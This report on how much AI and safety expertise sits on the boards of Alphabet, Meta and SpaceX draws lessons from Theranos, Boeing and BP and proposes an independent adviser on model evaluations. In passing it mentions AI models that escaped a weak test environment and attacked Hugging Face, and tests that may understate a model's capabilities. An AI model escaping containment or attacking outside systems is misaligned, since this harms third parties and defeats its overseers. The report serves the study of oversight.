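| SpaceX | Elon Musk (chair) | Chief executive and chief technology officer | Neither | No |
| SpaceX | Antonio Gracias | Founder of the investment firm Valor | Neither | Not described as such |
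| SpaceX | Ira Ehrenpreis | Tesla investor and director | Neither | Yes |
| SpaceX | Randy Glein | Venture capitalist with a background in aerospace engineering | Neither | Yes |
| SpaceX | Roelof Botha | Venture capitalist; former finance chief of PayPal | Neither | Yes |

Two of these 27 people have technical expertise, and none has safety expertise. Only one of the two, Frances Arnold, is an independent director, and a stricter reader might exclude her because designing enzymes with AI is very different from training a chatbot. A looser rule that counted running an AI company as expertise would add the three chief executives, none of whom is independent.

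Eleven of Meta's 12 directors are independent, a higher share than at Alphabet, but the board has no AI expertise by this rule. Meta credits Songhurst with AI experience, but as an investor. At SpaceX, even the independent directors have old ties to Musk. Business Reporter's *IPO-bound SpaceX's board is stacked with Musk empire loyalists* notes that Ehrenpreis also sits on the board of Tesla, Musk's car company. Botha was PayPal's finance chief when Musk ran it, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Picks Sequoia’s Roelof Botha to Board Days After IPO* (2026).

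### A computer scientist as chair

Alphabet told its shareholders that its board has "unparalleled technical and scientific depth". The claim is reasonable for computing and science in general. Hennessy founded the chip company MIPS and won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, and few directors could better judge a plan to spend billions of dollars on AI chips.

Computer architects have to watch for manufacturers who tune a chip to score well on a benchmark, whereas people who test frontier models for dangerous capabilities mostly worry about scores that understate what the model can do. Hennessy would surely see that 20 failures out of 20 is a small sample, but nothing in his biography suggests he could tell whether the staff had got the model's best performance. He could probably learn this faster than most directors.

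Frances Arnold might be more useful on biological risks. She is a protein engineer, so she could probably judge a model's advice on making a protein. She is not on Alphabet's risk committee, although Alphabet opens its committee meetings to all directors.

Amazon, which also trains its own models, went further in April 2024 when it appointed Andrew Ng to its board. Ng founded Google Brain, one of Google's main AI research teams, and was later chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. He easily passes the technical test and could notice when an executive gave a vague answer about how the company had trained a model. But he is not a safety researcher, and in 2015 he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A board with Ng on it would probably judge claims about a model's capabilities better than a board of generalists would, but it might take claims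 about risks less seriously.

### Which committee looks at AI risk

Alphabet created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. Its charter, Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee*, requires at least four meetings a year. The members can question any employee, inspect any company record and hire advisers at Alphabet's expense, all without management's consent. They could therefore hire an evaluator to examine a Gemini model, although the charter doesn't mention AI.

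It isn't clear whether AI is the committee's job. Alphabet says the committee oversees its main legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, "including those related to AI, as needed", while the full board oversees AI strategy and risk. But under the charter, the committee isn't responsible for risks that the full board oversees directly. If tests showed that a Gemini model could help someone make a biological weapon, the committee and the board could each reasonably think the other was dealing with it.

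Ferguson chairs the committee, and Chávez and Washington are its other members. The same three make up Alphabet's Audit Committee, which met 13 times in 2025. They are well placed to notice weak financial controls, but none of them passes the test for AI expertise, although Chávez has a master's degree in computer science.

Meta's board divides oversight between two committees, both created in June 2025. Killefer chairs the audit and privacy committee, which oversees "product compliance", including for generative AI. Compliance mostly means obeying the law, and a legal model can still be dangerous. The risk and strategy committee helps the board balance the company's growth plans against its risks. Its members are Songhurst, Andreessen, John Arnold and White, and it met twice in 2025.

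Meta's arrangements for privacy are much stricter than those for dangerous AI capabilities. Under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, members of the audit and privacy committee must meet minimum requirements on privacy and compliance. An independent assessor also reviews the privacy programme every two years. Meta could adopt similar measures for dangerous AI capabilities by appointing a director who has tested models and an assessor who reports to the committee.

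The audit committee is the only SpaceX committee that must be made up entirely of independent directors, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX IPO filing shows Elon Musk can retain board control* (2026). SpaceX chose Glein to chair it, and Botha joined in June 2026. An audit committee mainly oversees the accounts, and both men are better qualified for that than for judging what Grok can do.

Neither Alphabet's charter nor Meta's description of its committees includes an explicit power to delay a model, which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has. The full boards could order a delay, but they would first have to hear about the problem.

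### Who judges a model first

At Google, several groups of executives and researchers can assess a model before any outside director hears about it. Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, leads the council on AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things people can). Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks, these two councils and Google's Trust & Compliance Council may review the company's response when tests suggest that a model is approaching a dangerous level of capability. Kent Walker, Alphabet's chief legal officer, co-chairs the Trust & Compliance Council.

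The members of DeepMind's councils know far more about frontier models than Alphabet's outside directors do, but they work for the company that wants to release the models. Alphabet works with outside evaluators, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The risk committee's charter lets it invite anyone to its meetings, so its members could ask Apollo to brief them without executives present. That would be cheap and wouldn't require a new director.

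Meta makes senior managers responsible for identifying and assessing its main risks and for reporting the most significant ones to the board, so managers decide which risks to report. This may work well enough for ordinary business risks, but it works less well for a new kind of model, because it is often unclear whether an odd test result means anything.

Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technology officer and chair, so he runs both the company that develops Grok and the board that is supposed to question its decisions. Most of xAI's co-founders left between February and late March 2026, which SpaceX did not disclose in its June share-sale filing, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. Anthropic's case for generalist directors depends on management having deep technical knowledge, so it is weaker for xAI after so many senior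 researchers have left. An outside director would want to know who still understands the safety tests.

Gracias has another conflict of interest, which makes him unlikely to be neutral about whether xAI should slow down. According to the radio station WHBL, subsidiaries tied to xAI signed three AI infrastructure leases, worth about $20.2 billion, with his firm, Valor.

### What shareholders asked for

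In 2023, investors asked Alphabet to set up a risk oversight committee. *Establish a Risk Oversight Committee* (Investor Alliance for Human Rights, 2023) gives AI as one of several reasons for doubting that the Audit Committee could do the job. The proposal got 8.40% of the vote, according to ICCR (2023), a coalition of faith-based and other investors. In 2024, investors proposed adding AI oversight to a committee charter. They argued in *AI Principles and Board Oversight* (Investor Alliance for Human Rights, 2024) that it was unclear how the board weighed Alphabet's AI principles against its financial goals.

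SHARE (2026), a Canadian shareholder group acting for a church pension plan, tried again with Proposal 12, asking Alphabet to make the Audit Committee formally responsible for overseeing AI and its risks to human rights. SHARE complained that Alphabet had removed human rights from its committee charters in October 2025, and named Microsoft and Cisco among the companies that had already given a committee responsibility for AI.

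Alphabet replied that the whole board should oversee AI because it affects so much of the business, and that broad charters let committees adapt as risks change. The first point is a good one, since it would be strange for seven of ten directors to leave the company's most important technology to the other three. But the full board can still make the final decisions after a few members have studied the evidence properly, as it already does with the accounts.

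Proposal 12 got only 3.73% of the vote. Page and Brin control 52.7% of Alphabet's votes through Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, so they can defeat any proposal by themselves. It would be easy to blame them for this result, but most other shareholders seem to have opposed the proposal too. Shareholders cast about 12.37 billion votes on it, 461 million of them in favour. If all 8.36 billion Class B votes went against it, support among the other votes was:

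461 million / (12.37 billion − 8.36 billion) ≈ 11.5%

That figure is an upper limit, because support among other shareholders was lower if any Class B holders voted yes or didn't vote. The founders' control made a much bigger difference to a proposal to give every share one vote, which got 31% support overall but an estimated 96% without the Class B shares.

The other shareholders may have had a good reason to reject Proposal 12. SHARE said that making the Audit Committee responsible for overseeing AI would ensure that the board had "the specialized expertise" it needed. But the proposal would have given that job to Ferguson, Chávez and Washington, who already sat on the risk committee, and changing the charter would not have added to their expertise in testing models.

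Requests for information got more support. A proposal for a report on how Alphabet oversees the data it uses for AI got 12.2% of the vote, or up to about 38% excluding Class B shares. A similar proposal at Meta got about 10%, according to vote counts published by Boardroom Alpha. Meta replied that its audit and privacy committee already oversaw the matter. None of the 20 shareholder proposals at the two companies in 2026 asked for a director with AI expertise.

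Alphabet seems more likely to have created its risk committee because of a lawsuit it settled with shareholders than because of Proposal 12. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Is Rethinking Board Risk Oversight* discusses the lawsuit alongside the change. If the lawsuit was the reason, it produced the committee that investors had failed to get by voting in 2023. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests that Proposal 12 prompted the change, because Alphabet created the committee before the vote, but the proposal already includes a complaint about the new committee's charter.

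SpaceX's shareholders have even less power. Musk can elect the entire board, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, an amended share-sale filing. Fortune (2026) reports that only Class B shareholders can remove him and that he controls their votes, so he can't be removed without his consent. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objected in its *Letter to SpaceX* (2026) that this arrangement has no end date.

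The same control would make it easy for a founder to improve a board. Musk could elect a safety researcher to SpaceX's board without anyone else's vote, and Page and Brin could together do the same at Alphabet.

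## Theranos and Boeing: boards that lacked the relevant expertise

Boards in other industries have also had to judge technical claims that most of their members could not check. Theranos, a blood-testing company in California, made a false claim about what its machine could do, and Boeing made a mistaken one about how likely the software on its 737 MAX airliner was to cause a disaster. Boeing is the more useful case because a legal settlement later required it to add expertise to its board, and an accident in 2024 gives some idea of how much that helped.

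### What Theranos claimed

Theranos told investors that its portable analyser could run comprehensive blood tests on a few drops from a finger. The company was valued at $9 billion in 2014, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). In March 2018 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged Theranos and its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, with fraud. According to the SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018), they had raised more than $700 million through exaggerated or false statements.

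Theranos's analyser ran only about 12 of the more than 200 tests the company offered, according to the SEC complaint quoted in *SEC charges Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes with 'massive fraud'*. Theranos ran the rest on other manufacturers' machines, some of which it had modified to take finger-prick samples. Holmes and the company settled, so the SEC never had to prove this against them in court, but in 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

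Theranos had a distinguished board. At various times it included the former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, the former defence secretary William Perry and the retired Marine general James Mattis. Two members had medical training. Bill Frist was a heart surgeon before he led the Senate's Republicans, and William Foege was an epidemiologist who had run the Centers for Disease Control.

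Surgeons and epidemiologists rely on blood test results, but they don't normally have to check whether a new analyser is accurate. That is a job for someone who has run a clinical laboratory. Frist, a surgeon, and Foege, an epidemiologist, may have reassured the other directors because they knew much more about medicine than Kissinger did, but neither man's expertise was in laboratory testing.

### What a laboratory specialist would have asked

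| Question | What the answer would show |
|---|---|
| Which machine ran each test? | Whether the company's own analyser did the work |
| How far apart are the results when the same patient gives blood from a finger and from a vein? | Whether finger-prick results are accurate |
| How much do the results vary when you run one sample 20 times? | Whether the machine is consistent |
| Did you dilute small samples to run them on machines built for larger ones? | Whether the modifications could cause errors |
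| Which machine analysed the samples that outside examiners sent to check the laboratory? | Whether outside checks covered the company's own analyser |

A lay director could have asked about the machines and understood the answer, though a specialist would have thought to ask sooner, because laboratories commonly own analysers from several manufacturers. The questions about accuracy and consistency require knowing how much error is tolerable. An error of 10% hardly matters in a vitamin D reading, but the same error in a sodium reading could send a healthy patient to hospital.

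Holmes also misled investors with product demonstrations, according to the SEC's *Elizabeth Holmes, et al. and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani*. A demonstration can persuade directors to take a technology seriously, as one of GPT-4 did at OpenAI, but managers choose what to show. Theranos's managers could choose one of the 12 tests that worked on their machine. A director who picked one test at random from a menu of 200 and asked to see the machine that ran it would have had about a 94% chance of discovering that Theranos's machine didn't run every test. Two such checks would have raised the chance above 99%. Both figures assume that the staff answered honestly.

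This takes almost no effort, and directors of an AI developer could do something similar. They could choose a few test transcripts at random instead of reading only the ones in management's slides, and ask which version of the model produced them and with what tools.

### A founder with the votes

A laboratory specialist on the Theranos board who saw through the claim might not have achieved much, because Holmes had majority voting control. A shareholder with most of the votes can elect the directors and usually remove them, so Holmes could have replaced a specialist who became troublesome. She held that control until her settlement with the SEC made her give it up. She also paid $500,000, returned 18.9 million shares and accepted a ten-year ban from running a public company, according to RAPS (2018), an association of regulatory professionals.

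A specialist on Theranos's board could still have resigned publicly or gone to the agencies that inspect laboratories. Investors would have found it hard to ignore the departure of the only director who understood the machine. But a director can resign only once, and resigning is a poor substitute for being able to win a vote. A safety researcher on SpaceX's board would be in a similar position, because Elon Musk controls the votes there.

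### The duty to monitor central risks

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporate law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports, but it doesn't require anyone to send them reports. That falls under a separate duty, which lawyers call the Caremark duty after a 1996 decision. Directors breach it if they make no real attempt to set up a system that keeps them informed of the company's central risks, or if they have one and consciously ignore what they learn from it.

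Shareholders who sue must show bad faith, which means that the directors knew they were failing in their duty. Gross negligence isn't enough. The judge in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) repeated an earlier court's view that such a claim is "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

Shareholders of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell got further than most in suing their company's directors. In 2015 an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, killed three people and forced Blue Bell to recall all its products and lay off over a third of its workforce, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, reversed a lower court's ruling and allowed the suit to go ahead.

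The shareholders said Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing food safety and no rule that managers must report on it. Managers gave the directors some favourable information but withheld reports that were much less favourable. The directors argued that the company had complied with food regulations. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the court replied that nominal compliance didn't show that the board itself was monitoring safety.

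None of these failings concerned the directors' knowledge of bacteria, so Blue Bell's board could probably have satisfied the court without a microbiologist if it had tried to find out whether the ice cream was safe. The Caremark duty therefore pushes boards to get information but does little to ensure that any director can understand it.

### What Boeing's board lacked before the first crash

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their position tended to push the plane's nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. The software relied on a single outside sensor, which birds, lightning or freezing temperatures could easily disrupt. Boeing found in an internal analysis that a failure could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but it assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds and so concluded that a hazardous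 failure was almost inconceivable.

This risk claim depended on the pilot as the safeguard. A director with aviation safety experience might well have asked what the four-second figure was based on, especially as the manuals for US airlines gave pilots no specific information about MCAS. On 29 October 2018, the software repeatedly forced down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX, which crashed into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people on board. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

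Boeing's shareholders sued the directors, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Zurn let most of the case proceed. At that stage a judge has to assume that the shareholders' specific allegations are true, and the case never reached trial. The allegations still deserve some weight, because the shareholders had obtained more than 44,000 company documents and the judge found that the directors' own exhibits supported the allegations.

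According to the complaint, many of the board's seats had gone to political insiders or executives with financial expertise. But the court based its ruling on the board's failure to set up oversight of airplane safety. None of the board's five committees was responsible for it. The audit committee dealt with risk in general but concentrated on financial risk. When the board approved the 737 MAX in August 2011, no director asked whether larger engines would affect safety, according to three people who were there. The directors asked about the engine options, the schedule and the penalties in customer contracts.

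Boeing had an internal body that reviewed safety problems, but it had no link to the board. In summer 2018 a manager at the 737 factory warned the head of the programme that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane. Neither this warning nor similar complaints from other employees reached the directors.

The directors argued that they had overseen safety by following the plane's progress through certification by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Zurn rejected this for the same reason the court had rejected Blue Bell's argument. It was also a bad argument on the facts, because Boeing had misled the FAA about MCAS. Outside reviews, including METR's reviews of Anthropic, are only as reliable as the evidence the reviewers receive.

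### What it lacked between the crashes

Chief executive Dennis Muilenburg first wrote to the board about the Lion Air crash a week after it happened. In a half-page email, he said the company believed the fleet was safe. He did not mention MCAS. A few days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had not told pilots about the software. Muilenburg assured the board that this was "categorically false".

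Boeing's directors first met about the crash 25 days after it happened. The meeting was an optional call, and nobody took minutes. Management's talking points for the call explained MCAS and a planned software change, so the directors who joined may well have learned what MCAS was. At its December meeting, the board set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash and other matters. In February, it decided to delay any investigation of its own until the regulators had finished theirs.

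Soon after the first crash, the FAA had estimated that without a fix MCAS would cause a fatal crash about once every two to three years. Boeing's own assessment agreed. If such crashes happen at random and on average T years apart, the chance of at least one within t years is:

1 − e^(−t/T)

The second crash came 132 days after the first, so t is about 0.36 years. If T is between two and three years, the chance of another crash within those 132 days was 11% to 17%.

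A director doesn't need an engineering degree to see that one fatal crash every two to three years is far too many for an airliner. But according to the complaint, management told the board that the plane was safe and did not brief it on the risks of MCAS. This is the strongest evidence that Boeing's problem between the crashes was mainly that the board lacked information.

The directors still had reason to ask questions because they had read the press reports, but Zurn found no record of any of them requesting more written information about MCAS. Five days after the second crash, Arthur Collins suggested to the lead director, David Calhoun, that they devote a whole board meeting to quality. He reminded Calhoun that they had both served on the board of Medtronic, a medical device maker, where every meeting began with product safety, before finances.

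So a habit from another dangerous industry prompted the board's first serious attempt at oversight. That supports Anthropic's argument for directors like Vas Narasimhan, who runs a drug company, but only modestly, because Collins had the same experience before the first crash and doesn't seem to have used it. His email also hurt the directors in court, where Zurn treated it as evidence that they knew what a board ought to do, and so as evidence of bad faith.

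### The settlement

The parties settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million. The directors' insurers paid all of it to Boeing, and the directors denied any wrongdoing. The settlement was the largest Caremark recovery in Delaware's history, but only about 1% of the more than $20 billion the crashes had cost the company. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022), the shareholders' lawyer told the judge that it would have been very difficult to hold the directors liable for the first crash. He thought the claim about the months between the crashes was stronger.

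Boeing also agreed that at least three directors would have knowledge or experience of aviation, engineering or product safety oversight. Two already did, so the company had to add one. An engineer who had never worked on an aircraft would qualify. The requirement was binding for at least four years, a minimum that would have ended around early 2026.

A shareholder, Walter Ryan, wanted Boeing to appoint to its board a pilot qualified to fly its most advanced plane. His lawyer argued that people who had tested the 737 MAX in simulators knew about the problem and had no direct connection to the board. The court approved the settlement without requiring such an appointment. After the first crash, a pilot on the board might have quickly seen how serious it was that crews had not known about the MCAS software. But Boeing's chief technical pilot had seen the software "running rampant" in a simulator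 in 2016, and he helped keep it out of the FAA's report. He had reasons to hide the problem, so his knowledge was no use to the board.

The settlement created an ombudsperson with whom employees who did certification work for the FAA could raise concerns confidentially. It also strengthened the Aerospace Safety Committee, which the board had created in August 2019. All committee members had to be independent and, as far as possible, have relevant expertise. Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer had to report to the committee and the full board at least twice a year.

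### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at 15,000 feet, leaving a hole in the plane's side. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries. Boeing's workers had removed the plug's four bolts to repair faulty rivets and had not put them back. None of the workers there on the day of the removal had experience of opening door plugs, and nobody recorded the removal or inspected the work.

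Shareholders sued again, arguing that a company should face stiffer liability if it fails again after promising reforms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026). Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026 (*In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*). Her two rulings show how much the board's routine had changed.

| | At the time of the Lion Air crash | At the time of the door-plug failure |
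|---|---|---|
| Committee responsible for airplane safety | None | Aerospace Safety Committee, with at least 23 meetings between January 2022 and July 2024 |
| Safety at board meetings | Not a regular topic | On the agenda of every meeting |
| News of serious incidents | When the chief executive chose to write | Within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable |
| First meeting after the accident | An optional call 25 days later | A committee meeting within a day |
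| Directors' own inquiries | Put off until regulators had finished | Some committee members were due to join a factory inspection 13 days later |

These are large improvements, and AI developers could easily copy most of them. If OpenAI had adopted a similar 24-hour rule for serious test failures, its safety committee would have had a chance to act before the company's models attacked Hugging Face.

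The reforms didn't prevent the accident, and later inquiries found problems beyond a single careless repair. Zurn recounts that an FAA audit listed 97 alleged rule violations, several of them at Spirit AeroSystems, the Boeing supplier that had built the fuselage. The National Transportation Safety Board attributed the accident to a series of production mishaps symptomatic of "systemic nonconformance issues". The Department of Justice concluded that Boeing had breached a 2021 agreement requiring it to improve its compliance, although a federal judge complained that it wasn't clear how Boeing had breached it.

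Boeing's directors had received reports for years that workers were wrongly "stamping" steps, which means certifying them as complete when they were not. Managers told the directors about new training and analyses of the root causes, but in 2023 they reported that the rate of false stamps had held steady since 2021 and that their efforts had not yet produced a meaningful improvement. False stamping is closely related to the problem of the four missing bolts on one plane, though it would be unfair to blame the directors for the bolts themselves. The directors had acted on some problems, for example by approving a $100 million investment in Spirit in October 2023, and some of Boeing's troubles had causes they could not control, such as the loss of experienced workers in the pandemic.

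Zurn concluded that this was an ongoing risk that management was working on, and that it gave the directors no clear signal to intervene. That may well be right legally, since the shareholders had to show bad faith, but it is less reassuring by a higher standard. The committee's members had extensive engineering, aviation or safety experience, and after three years with no change in the rate of false stamps, they should have asked what rate would stop the production line. It was the FAA that froze the planned increase in 737 MAX production, nearly three weeks after the accident.

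The shareholders devoted 95 pages of their complaint to reports they regarded as warnings. Boeing's lawyers replied that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", and the judge agreed. This is a good legal argument, but it is slightly worrying as a description of what boards face. When directors receive many reports, someone has to pick out the few that matter. A specialist should be better at that than a generalist, though Boeing's experience is only weak evidence that specialists will do it.

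The 2026 ruling also makes the Caremark duty look less useful for AI. *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, by Boeing's defence lawyers Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, stresses the ruling's distinction between breaking the law, which directors may not knowingly allow, and business risk, which courts mostly leave to directors' judgement. Aircraft makers work under detailed safety rules, but AI developers have far fewer, so a court could treat many decisions about a dangerous model as business risk. A director who got full reports, discussed them and released the model anyway would probably not be held liable to shareholders.

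### Could not understand, were not told, did not ask

When a board wrongly accepts a technical claim, its directors may not have understood the evidence, may not have been told about it, or may not have asked. Usually more than one of these is true, but they call for different remedies.

Theranos comes closest to a case where the board failed because it lacked understanding. Even if Holmes had given her directors honest figures on how far finger-prick results differed from those of ordinary blood tests, most could not have said whether the difference was acceptable. Boeing's four-second assumption is another example, since a layperson reading it would have had little reason to object. A specialist can help in such cases, either as a director or as an adviser.

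Between the crashes, Boeing's directors were mostly not told about the aircraft's problems, just as OpenAI directors were not told about ChatGPT and read about it on Twitter. Putting three aircraft engineers on the board would have helped only if they had looked for the information that managers withheld. A board with technical experts also needs reports that managers can't edit, a confidential way for employees to reach it, or someone who can investigate for it, such as the independent expert who later reported to BP's directors.

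The failure to ask is the hardest to excuse, because some of the best questions needed no training. A director of Theranos could have asked whose machines were in the laboratory, and a director of Boeing could have asked in November 2018 what would happen if the sensor failed again. Expertise helps a little, since people ask more readily about what they know. But Collins knew how a board should oversee safety and waited until after the second crash to speak up, and the experts on Boeing's new committee heard for years that false stamping was not improving. Directors also need time and need to be willing to annoy a chief executive who says everything is fine.

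## BP: an independent expert reporting to the board

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower. Flammable liquid and vapour escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. Two years later, BP's board hired an outside expert to check the company's safety reforms and report to the directors for five years. The appointment is probably the clearest precedent for giving a board of generalists a technical adviser. The Deepwater Horizon disaster happened during those five years, in a part of BP's business that the adviser did not cover.

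### The Baker panel

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, urged BP to commission an independent panel on its safety culture (*CSB Issues Urgent Safety Recommendation to BP Global Board*, 2005). BP appointed an 11-member panel chaired by former secretary of state James Baker. BP's chief executive chose the members, and each was due to receive $100,000, which could have made them reluctant to criticise the company.

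The panel's charter gave it some protection. Only a majority of the panel could remove a member, and only for good cause. The panel could hire its own staff at BP's expense and see almost anything that wasn't legally privileged. BP could correct factual errors in the report but had no control over the final text.

The charter also prohibited the panel from assigning blame. According to CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007), the panel found no evidence that BP had deliberately skimped on safety to save money, while the Chemical Safety Board blamed drastic cost-cutting. The agency's chair nevertheless praised the panel's work as "thorough, independent, and credible" (Merritt, in *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*).

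The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) focused on process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks, rather than on accidents such as falls. It found that BP often knew about its problems and didn't fix them. At the refinery in Toledo, Ohio, BP's auditors found 44 pressure safety valves overdue for testing in 2001 and 54 in 2004. In mid-2005 BP's refining business had 2,378 unfinished corrective tasks, about 760 of them overdue.

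The panel recommended that BP's board engage an independent monitor for at least five years, because one more audit would not have solved the problem. The monitor would report annually on BP's progress with the panel's ten recommendations. BP was to provide technical support, including experts on refining, process safety and corporate culture. The board was to publish each report and set up a process to keep the monitor independent.

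The panel thought the board needed more than a monitor. It also told the board to work out what resources it needed to challenge what management reported about safety, and said these might include more expertise.

### How BP appointed Duane Wilson

BP (2007) announced that its board had appointed L. Duane Wilson with effect from 1 May. Wilson was a chemical engineer who had joined the oil company Conoco in 1962, managed its process engineering and retired 40 years later as a vice president of its successor, ConocoPhillips. He had also been a member of the Baker panel, so he understood its recommendations, but he was perhaps not the person most likely to question them.

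Wilson reported to the chair of the board's safety, ethics and environment committee rather than to an executive. In 2010 he visited all five US refineries and kept the committee informed between his annual reports. BP's announcement did not include his fee or staffing. These details matter because one person can't inspect five refineries closely, and an adviser who needs the fee may hesitate to annoy the client.

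In March 2007 the Chemical Safety Board recommended that BP appoint an outside director with experience of refineries and process safety, and put that person on the safety committee. BP hired Wilson instead and took several other steps, such as giving the committee a quarterly set of safety figures called the Orange Book.

### What Wilson found

BP's *Annual Report and Form 20-F 2010* (2011) summarises Wilson's third and fourth reports. In March 2010 he found that BP had made significant improvements in response to all ten recommendations, and that nearly all its common measures of process safety had improved. He also found that much work remained. Some employees were working too much overtime, and the refineries needed to better manage the automatic systems that shut equipment down in an emergency.

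By Wilson's next report, in February 2011, average overtime was at or near industry norms and work on the shutdown systems had sped up. This is decent evidence that naming a problem in a public report and returning a year later helps to get it fixed. He also found that BP's refineries still sometimes needed his input to identify a safety problem or respond to it in time. This suggests his work was useful, but the refineries' reliance on him was a concern because his term was due to end in 2012.

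Wilson's most useful finding for the directors was that BP was telling them about only some of its overdue safety tasks. The Baker panel had wanted overdue tasks reported to executives and the board, but four years later BP was reporting only those that came from audits and accident investigations. A director could have asked for the full list without any knowledge of refining, but would first have had to know that the reports were incomplete.

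His reports did not establish whether the refineries were safe. In October 2009, during his third year, the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, proposed $87.4 million in penalties at Texas City. It issued 270 citations for failing to fix hazards covered by a 2005 settlement and 439 other citations, which BP contested. In August 2010, BP agreed to pay $50.6 million over the 270 citations.

Wilson and OSHA could both have been right. He was measuring progress at five refineries since 2007, while OSHA was checking whether one refinery had kept its promises. But a director who read only Wilson's summary might have mistaken "much better" for "good enough". An adviser to an AI developer could likewise truthfully tell the board that the company's evaluations had improved every quarter, even if its models' capabilities had grown faster than the evaluations had improved. The board should therefore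 ask its adviser whether the evidence is adequate for the board's decision, as well as whether it has improved.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing eleven people. The disaster showed how limited Wilson's remit was, but not much about the quality of his advice, because his job covered only the refineries.

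At the time, none of BP's outside directors had a background in refining and process safety, and none of those on the safety committee had one in offshore drilling, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). The board had an adviser on refining, but neither an adviser nor an expert director on drilling.

Some people had warned of trouble in advance. Pension funds that sued BP cited a *Fortune* article about an internal document from December 2008 warning executives that engineers and operating staff in the Gulf did not fully understand major process safety hazards (New York and Ohio (2011)). According to the same complaint, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT who had served on the Baker panel with Wilson, told colleagues in January 2010 that BP was "an accident waiting to happen".

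An adviser allowed to examine drilling would have had a fair chance of finding that document, and an obvious reason to call Leveson. But the adviser would not have been on the rig when the crew misread a pressure test a few hours before the explosion. A wider remit would probably have made this kind of disaster somewhat less likely, but it's hard to claim it would have prevented this one.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board argued that BP needed an expert director even though it had Wilson. The Orange Book had gaps, and directors without the right background could end up relying on an employee to point them out. An expert director could have noticed the gaps and asked about them. The argument is plausible, but the agency put it partly as a question and did not show that any particular gap would have led a director to look into Macondo.

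In May 2016 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board closed its recommendation as met by acceptable alternative action. Its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* gives among the reasons that BP was using an independent expert and had added several directors with relevant backgrounds. BP had at first used an adviser in place of expert directors, but the directors who joined after the blowout included Frank Bowman, a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme and served on the Baker panel.

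BP's own investigators made 26 recommendations after the blowout. At first the safety committee planned to track them through quarterly reports from BP's internal audit staff and updates from executives, the kind of arrangement the Baker panel had thought insufficient for refineries. BP later appointed a second independent expert, Carl Sandlin, to track the drilling reforms.

### Designing the role for an AI developer

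If the board of an AI developer wants an adviser to check the company's model evaluations, the directors should hire the adviser themselves, for a fixed term of several years. An adviser has a reason to find the evaluations satisfactory if the head of evaluations can decline to renew the contract. The directors could also adopt the Baker panel's rule that nobody can remove a member without good cause.

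The adviser also needs a direct route to the directors. The Chemical Safety Board's report on Macondo describes the lack of one at the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand, where a methane explosion killed many of the miners in November 2010. A mine safety consultant had visited the site eight times and found major legal compliance problems, but the board's safety committee knew little about them. An insurance survey had identified the risk of a methane explosion, but the board did not know the survey's results.

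An adviser on model evaluations needs direct access to the evidence as well as to the directors. An adviser who sees only management's slides can check little beyond the arithmetic. The adviser should be able to read transcripts chosen at random, talk to the staff who ran the tests, and rerun a test with better tools or prompts. A model's failure in 20 out of 20 attempts is much stronger evidence that it lacks a capability if the adviser has also tried to make it succeed.

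Scope is harder to get right, because the board must choose it before knowing where the next problem will be. Even a broad-sounding remit, such as "check the model evaluations", might not have covered the contractor conversations in which Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off, since those were not evaluations. An adviser who examined only the results of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests could have missed the weak test environment from which its models escaped. The board could let the adviser raise any catastrophic risk, even outside the main remit, and ask once a year which parts of the company no independent person has examined.

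An annual report would be too slow for a frontier AI developer. Refineries change gradually, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and had planned to launch its successor in October. An adviser who reported once a year could have missed both decisions. The adviser should report before each major release and before the company starts any test or training run that could itself be dangerous.

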